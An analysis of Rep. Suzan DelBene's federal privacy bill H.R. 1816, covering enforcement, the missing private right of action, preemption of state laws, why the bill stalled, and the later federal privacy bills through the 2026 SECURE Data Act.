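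The September 2018 version gave states more freedom because it had neither waiting period. DelBene added the 60-day wait in 2019 and the cure period in 2021. The 2021 version also let only attorneys general sue. Earlier versions had included any "other authorized State officer," which might have covered a body such as California's new privacy agency.

### The missing private right of action

No earlier version of the bill let consumers sue, although Hinshaw also reported that earlier versions had. The mistake may come from the section headed "Right of action" in the September 2018 and 2019 texts, which gave that right only to state officials.

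People who want a private right of action doubt that public agencies can enforce privacy law alone. Seventy-one employees cannot watch every app, and new leaders may not want them to. In April 2026 the FTC published a plan to enforce the law without "unduly burdening legitimate business activity" (Vickers and Swift, 2026, *FTC proposes flat budget in 2027 for antitrust, privacy enforcement*). Lawsuits can also compensate people. Under DelBene's bill, the runners would have received money only if the FTC had chosen to seek it for them.

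Supporters of a private right to sue have their best evidence in Illinois. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets people sue companies that collect fingerprints or face scans without consent, for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. In 2021 a court approved a $650 million settlement of a class action over Facebook's use of face recognition, and claimants received several hundred dollars each. Texas passed a biometric law in 2009 that only its attorney general could enforce, and no attorney general sued under it until 2022.

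Opponents of a private right to sue also cite Illinois and Texas. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every unlawful scan was a separate violation. The restaurant chain White Castle, which had used fingerprint scans for up to 9,500 employees, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. Opponents argue that sums like this force companies to settle even weak claims, and that much of the money goes to lawyers. In 2024 Texas won $1.4 billion from Meta, more than twice the Illinois settlement, without any private suits.

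Supporters can reply that these problems come from how the law is designed. Illinois amended its law in 2024 so that each person can recover only once. But even then, at $1,000 per runner, the fitness app would owe $300 million, perhaps for misreading a consent rule that lawyers interpret differently. A right to sue only over wilful violations would avoid most of that danger and still give the runners a remedy against a company that knowingly sold their routes. Given the FTC's small staff and the limits on state suits, H.R. 1816 would have been stronger with such a right.

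A private right of action would also have made it harder for the bill to win Republican support. IAPP counted 28 federal bills with a private right of action between January 2021 and late 2023, nearly all with only Democratic sponsors. The main exception was the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022, which had bipartisan support and was the only recent federal privacy bill to both include a private right of action and preempt (override) state laws.

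## Replacing state privacy laws, and why the bill never passed

DelBene's 2018 bill would have left state privacy laws in place. In 2019 she added a preemption clause, which would have overridden some of them, and in 2021 she replaced it with a much broader one. Business groups welcomed the change, but many Democrats would accept preemption only in exchange for stronger protections than the bill offered.

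### How the preemption clause grew

Neither 2018 text of the bill had a preemption clause. Without one, state laws on the same subject generally stay in force unless they conflict with the federal law. California had passed its privacy law in June 2018, so companies there would have had to follow both laws.

The 2019 text would have overridden state civil laws to the extent that they were meant to reduce privacy risks by regulating sensitive personal information. State constitutional, contract, tort and breach-notification law would have survived unless it was "substantially intended" to govern such data. Laws on fraud, wiretapping and Social Security numbers would have survived without that condition. States could also have kept extra rules for the hospitals, schools, banks and credit bureaus that federal sector laws cover.

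H.R. 1816 dropped most of these protections for state law. It barred states from adopting or enforcing any law "related to the data privacy or associated activities of covered entities." Courts can read "related to" very broadly, as the Supreme Court has done with a similar phrase in the federal law on employee benefits. The clause exempted only laws on breach notification, biometrics, wiretapping and public records. The National Law Review's *Information Transparency and Personal Data Control Act Introduced* mistakenly reports that the bill "does preempt" these laws, evidently because it omits the word "not."

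The bill did not define "covered entities." The term most likely meant the controllers, processors and third parties that the bill regulated. But federal health privacy law uses the term for hospitals and insurers, and a state defending its law could have argued for a narrower meaning.

Another clause would have let state attorneys general keep suing under "any civil or criminal statute" of their state. The clause applied only to the section on state enforcement, so it probably would not have preserved a state privacy law that the preemption section overrode.

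The act would have overridden state privacy laws when it took effect, about a year before the FTC's rules were due. In the meantime, Californians could have had neither their state's privacy rights nor the new federal ones.

### Three state laws under the bill

The effect on state law depended heavily on the version:

| State law | 2019 text | 2021 text |
|---|---|---|
| California's privacy law | Overridden for consumers' sensitive data; rules on employees arguably survive | Overridden |
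| Illinois's biometric law | Overridden for customers; arguably survives for employees | Survives |
| Washington's 2023 health-data law | Largely overridden | Overridden, except perhaps for biometric data |

The 2021 version, H.R. 1816, would have ended Californians' rights to see, correct and delete their data without providing binding equivalents. Californians would probably also have lost their right to sue over certain data breaches, because the bill's exception for state breach laws covered only those about notifying people. The bill would also have overridden the protections that California's workers were due to gain in 2023, while excluding employment data from its own consent rule.

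The 2021 version of the bill would have protected Illinois's biometric privacy law better than the 2019 version. The 2019 version classed biometric data as sensitive and made no exception for biometric laws, so it would have blocked future suits like the one over Facebook's face recognition. It might still have allowed suits like the one against White Castle, because its definition of sensitive data excluded information related to employment. The 2021 version added an exception that is badly worded, covering laws that set requirements "regarding biometric laws," but its purpose is clear. It would have preserved the Illinois law, including the private right of action that DelBene left out of her bill.

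Washington, DelBene's home state, passed its My Health My Data Act two years after she introduced H.R. 1816. The act protects health data held by companies outside the traditional health system and requires a person's signed authorization before a company sells it. H.R. 1816 had no exception for health laws, and would have stopped Washington from adopting this one. If the fitness app also recorded heart rates, the narrow reading of the bill's consent rule would have let it sell them without asking, as long as its privacy policy stated the purpose.

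### One national rule or a national minimum

In her 2021 article, DelBene wrote that the 280 million Americans outside California and Virginia lived in "the Wild West" for data. She argued that a national law would protect them all, and that separate state laws would be nearly impossible for consumers to understand and for small businesses to follow.

DelBene's main example was a passenger who boards a plane in Los Angeles with one set of privacy rights and lands in Arlington, Virginia, with another. This is wrong for most travelers, because both states' laws protect their residents, not visitors. Californians who fly to Virginia keep their rights under California law unless they are moving there.

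DelBene also argued that the United States could not influence privacy rules abroad without a policy of its own. "In the absence of domestic policy, it's unclear what we're striving for internationally," she told reporters, according to GeekWire. She credited Europe's privacy law with making data safer but thought its rules were too burdensome for small American businesses.

Only the argument about uniformity requires preempting state laws. A federal minimum that states could exceed would also have protected the 280 million people and given American diplomats a policy to promote. Federal health privacy law already lets states set stricter rules.

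Supporters of a federal minimum also argue that states can respond to new technology faster than Congress. By 2026, states including Virginia, Maryland, Connecticut, New Hampshire and Delaware had strengthened their existing privacy laws, for example on precise location and facial recognition (Quinlan, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, 2026). The privacy group EPIC cited Delaware's changes as an example of what a broad federal ban on state laws would prevent (*Delaware Expands Privacy Law, Charting Path for Other States*, 2026).

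The patchwork of state privacy laws has grown as DelBene predicted, from two states in March 2021 to 22 by June 2026, but it is less chaotic than she feared. All the state laws except California's share a structure and many definitions, according to an analysis cited in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round of federal privacy legislation* (Kerry, Brookings Institution, 2026). A company that complies with one of them has therefore done much of the work of complying with the next, although the recent amendments are making the laws less alike.

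Preemption is easier to defend when the federal law is strong. According to Kerry, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, was willing to accept it if the federal protections at least matched his state's. H.R. 1816's protections were weaker than California's. The bill would have helped people in the 48 states that had no general privacy law in 2021, but it would also have blocked the laws that 20 of those states have since passed. Many of those laws include access and deletion rights, which the bill lacked.

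### Support and criticism

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, backed the bill before DelBene introduced it. In a letter to her, the Chamber's Bradley (2021) called it "a much-needed step in the right direction" and praised the certainty it would give companies. The Chamber's *US Chamber Praises National Privacy Bill* (2021) stressed a single set of rules for businesses "no matter where they operate."

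In *Congresswoman DelBene Reintroduces Federal Data Privacy Bill* (2021), the Free State Foundation, a free-market think tank, agreed with DelBene's positions on preemption and private suits. It also acknowledged that her bill, unlike the California and Virginia laws, gave people no right to access, correct or delete their data.

The National Law Review lists four other supporters: the Main Street Privacy Coalition, which represents retailers and similar businesses; the technology trade groups TechNet and BSA; and the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist Democratic think tank. It describes the bill's backers as "consumer privacy and technology organizations" but names no consumer advocacy group among them.

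Privacy and consumer groups seem to have paid less attention to DelBene's bill than to the larger federal proposals that followed, but their objections to those proposals often apply to hers too. EPIC's *Protecting the Virtual You* (2025) warned Congress that a weak federal law built on "transparency" and implied consent would be "a disaster," because it would authorize existing surveillance practices. That criticism fits H.R. 1816 fairly well on the narrow reading of its consent rule, under which disclosing a purpose could replace asking for consent. It fits the 2019 version less well, because that version required express consent for most uses of sensitive data.

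MLex reported in March 2021 that many progressive Democrats in Congress wanted stronger rules than DelBene proposed. GeekWire noted that the bill did not address artificial intelligence or facial recognition. DelBene replied that Congress needed a basic privacy law first, and that without one it might never get to those subjects.

### Why it stalled

No committee or subcommittee ever voted on the bill, and no Republican ever cosponsored it. The reasons are partly a matter of inference.

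DelBene introduced the first version just over three months before the end of the Congress, which left little time to pass it, and Republicans controlled the House. These obstacles do not explain why the later versions failed. Democrats controlled the House from 2019 through 2022, and each of those bills had more than 20 months to advance.

The bill most likely failed because it would have both preempted state privacy laws and given individuals no right to sue over violations. Lawmakers who tried to negotiate a privacy law in 2019 and 2020 deadlocked over these two issues, according to MLex. DelBene sided with most Republicans on both, which gave progressive Democrats little reason to support her bill.

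IAPP counted seven bills between January 2021 and late 2023 that would have overridden stronger state privacy laws. Five had only Republican sponsors, one was bipartisan, and DelBene's had only Democratic sponsors.

It is harder to explain why no Republicans joined her. They may have disliked the FTC's new powers and 500 extra employees, and some were working on their own bill, the *Control Our Data Act*. DelBene said in 2021 that privacy "can be bipartisan," but her bill apparently offered Republicans too little for them to support a Democrat's version.

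IAPP suggested that each party might have to give up the clause it preferred, since the bipartisan consumer privacy bills of 2023 contained neither preemption nor a private right of action. But those bills were narrow. One only required manufacturers to tell buyers about cameras and microphones in smart devices. The bills are therefore weak evidence of what could pass in a general privacy law, where businesses' main demand is a single national standard.

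DelBene's lack of a seat on the Energy and Commerce Committee probably also hurt the bill's chances. By 2022, the committee's leaders were negotiating their own bill.

### The bills of 2022 and 2024

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 would have given companies partial preemption of state laws in exchange for strong limits on data collection, a ban on discriminatory uses of data and a limited right for consumers to sue. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53 to 2 on July 20, 2022. (Quinlan incorrectly writes that it never got out of committee.) The vote suggests most Democrats on the committee could accept preemption if they got enough in return.

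The 2022 bill failed because Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic speaker and a Californian, declined to bring it to the House floor. Kerry reports that California's leaders objected to losing parts of their state's law, although some influential California representatives were prepared to vote for the bill. A coalition of 48 advocacy groups had urged Pelosi to hold a vote.

In 2024 two lawmakers from DelBene's state, Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell and Republican Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, tried again with the American Privacy Rights Act. Each chaired the committee responsible for privacy in her chamber. Their bill kept limits on data collection and a right to sue, but would have overridden most state privacy laws. SecurityWeek reported that certain state laws on health data would survive, but Quinlan lists Washington's among those the bill would have displaced.

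A House subcommittee approved the 2024 bill in May, but the full committee never voted. McMorris Rodgers lost the support of Democrats and advocacy groups by dropping the civil rights provision to satisfy some Republicans. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on Cantwell's committee, opposed private lawsuits, and House Republican leaders made clear they would not take up the bill.

These failures make it doubtful that a better-drafted version of DelBene's bill would have become law. The 2022 and 2024 bills had bipartisan sponsors who led the relevant committees, but they still failed because of disputes over preemption, private lawsuits and civil rights.

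### Privacy and AI policy

DelBene stopped reintroducing her bill but kept campaigning for a national privacy law. According to IAPP, she argued in *Newsweek* in August 2023 that passing one was the first step toward making the United States "a global leader" in AI policy. McMorris Rodgers also wanted Congress to deal with privacy before AI.

In *Statement of Representative Suzan DelBene*, her testimony to Energy and Commerce the next month, DelBene (2023) said that AI developers need immense amounts of data but do not have to disclose where they get it, "because the U.S. has no national privacy standard." A national standard would not necessarily fix this. H.R. 1816 did not require companies to disclose their sources of data, and it excluded publicly available information from the information it classed as sensitive. Under the bill, an AI developer could have trained a model on people's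 public posts about their health without their consent.

At a 2024 Senate hearing, the law professor Ryan Calo warned that companies could use AI to work out how much each customer would pay, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Warn Senators AI is Upping the Urgency for Federal Privacy Law*. He also said that data minimization, which limits the data companies collect, could help. DelBene's bill had no binding limit on data collection.

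DelBene also testified that she had worked with the committee to strengthen the 2022 bill's "biannual impact assessments," in which companies would examine the privacy risks of their own practices, and to ensure that the FTC could see them. If she meant assessments every two years, they resembled the audits in H.R. 1816, which companies would also have had to give to the FTC. She still wanted a uniform national standard that the government could enforce and did not mention private suits.

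### The SECURE Data Act and the next Congress

House Republicans released the SECURE Data Act on April 22, 2026. Like H.R. 1816, it would require consent for processing sensitive data, override state laws and leave enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general. It would give companies at least 45 days to correct a violation, according to Hunton's *House Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill*, compared with 30 in DelBene's bill. Unlike DelBene's bill, it includes binding rights to access, correct and delete data.

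| | H.R. 1816 (2021) | 2022 bill | 2024 bill | SECURE Data Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Democrats | Both parties | Both parties | Republicans |
| State privacy laws | Overridden, with four exceptions | Partly overridden | Mostly overridden | Overridden if related to the bill's provisions |
| Private suits | No | Limited | Limited | No |
| Limits on data collection | Nonbinding | What a service needs, plus listed uses | What a service needs, plus listed uses | What disclosed purposes need |
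| Furthest stage | Referral to subcommittee | Full committee approval | Subcommittee approval | Subcommittee hearing |

The Chamber of Commerce told the subcommittee that it supports this bill too (Crenshaw, 2026, *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act*). The Free State Foundation (2026) favors it but expects preemption and private lawsuits to cause trouble again. Centrist Democrats were not entirely hostile. Third Way, a center-left think tank, called the bill a serious effort that "doesn't finish the job" (Whittaker, *Third Way Statement on SECURE Data Act*).

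At the subcommittee's hearing on June 3, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, said the bill would stop Maryland from banning the sale of sensitive data and stop Californians from deleting their data from all data brokers in one step. He also said it would override state laws on wiretapping and breach notification, which H.R. 1816 would have left in place, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026).

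EPIC's Fitzgerald (2026) testified that the bill was weaker than the weakest state law, and EPIC considers it worse than no federal law. Kerry, also a critic, calls it "close to" the lowest common denominator. Two Republicans also had doubts about consent. Kat Cammack of Florida wanted to require companies to get opt-in consent before sharing data, and Cliff Bentz of Oregon admitted that he often scrolls through policies and clicks "yes."

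DelBene does not appear to have taken a public position on the SECURE Data Act. None of her press releases from April 14 to June 10, as listed in Capitol Releases' *Suzan K. DelBene*, are about it, although one announced a bipartisan bill to require warrants for emails and other digital records. The Republican bill would create the single national standard she has long wanted, but she could have many reasons for her silence, including deference to Pallone, who complained that Republicans had written the bill without Democrats.

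By September, the chance of any comprehensive privacy law passing in 2026 was "vanishingly small," Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP told Quinlan. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. Bracy (2026) writes in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* that Pallone is in line to chair Energy and Commerce from January 2027, and that federal privacy legislation is among the committee's likely priorities.

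Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP* (2026) reported in April that Democrats generally favor a federal minimum and a private right of action. One existing model is Representative Zoe Lofgren's Online Privacy Act, which would create a separate privacy agency, according to Biometric Update's *House bill sets up new clash over federal privacy rules* (2026). But most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and President Trump could veto whatever passes, so Pallone will probably need Republican support. Republicans and business groups most want preemption in return.
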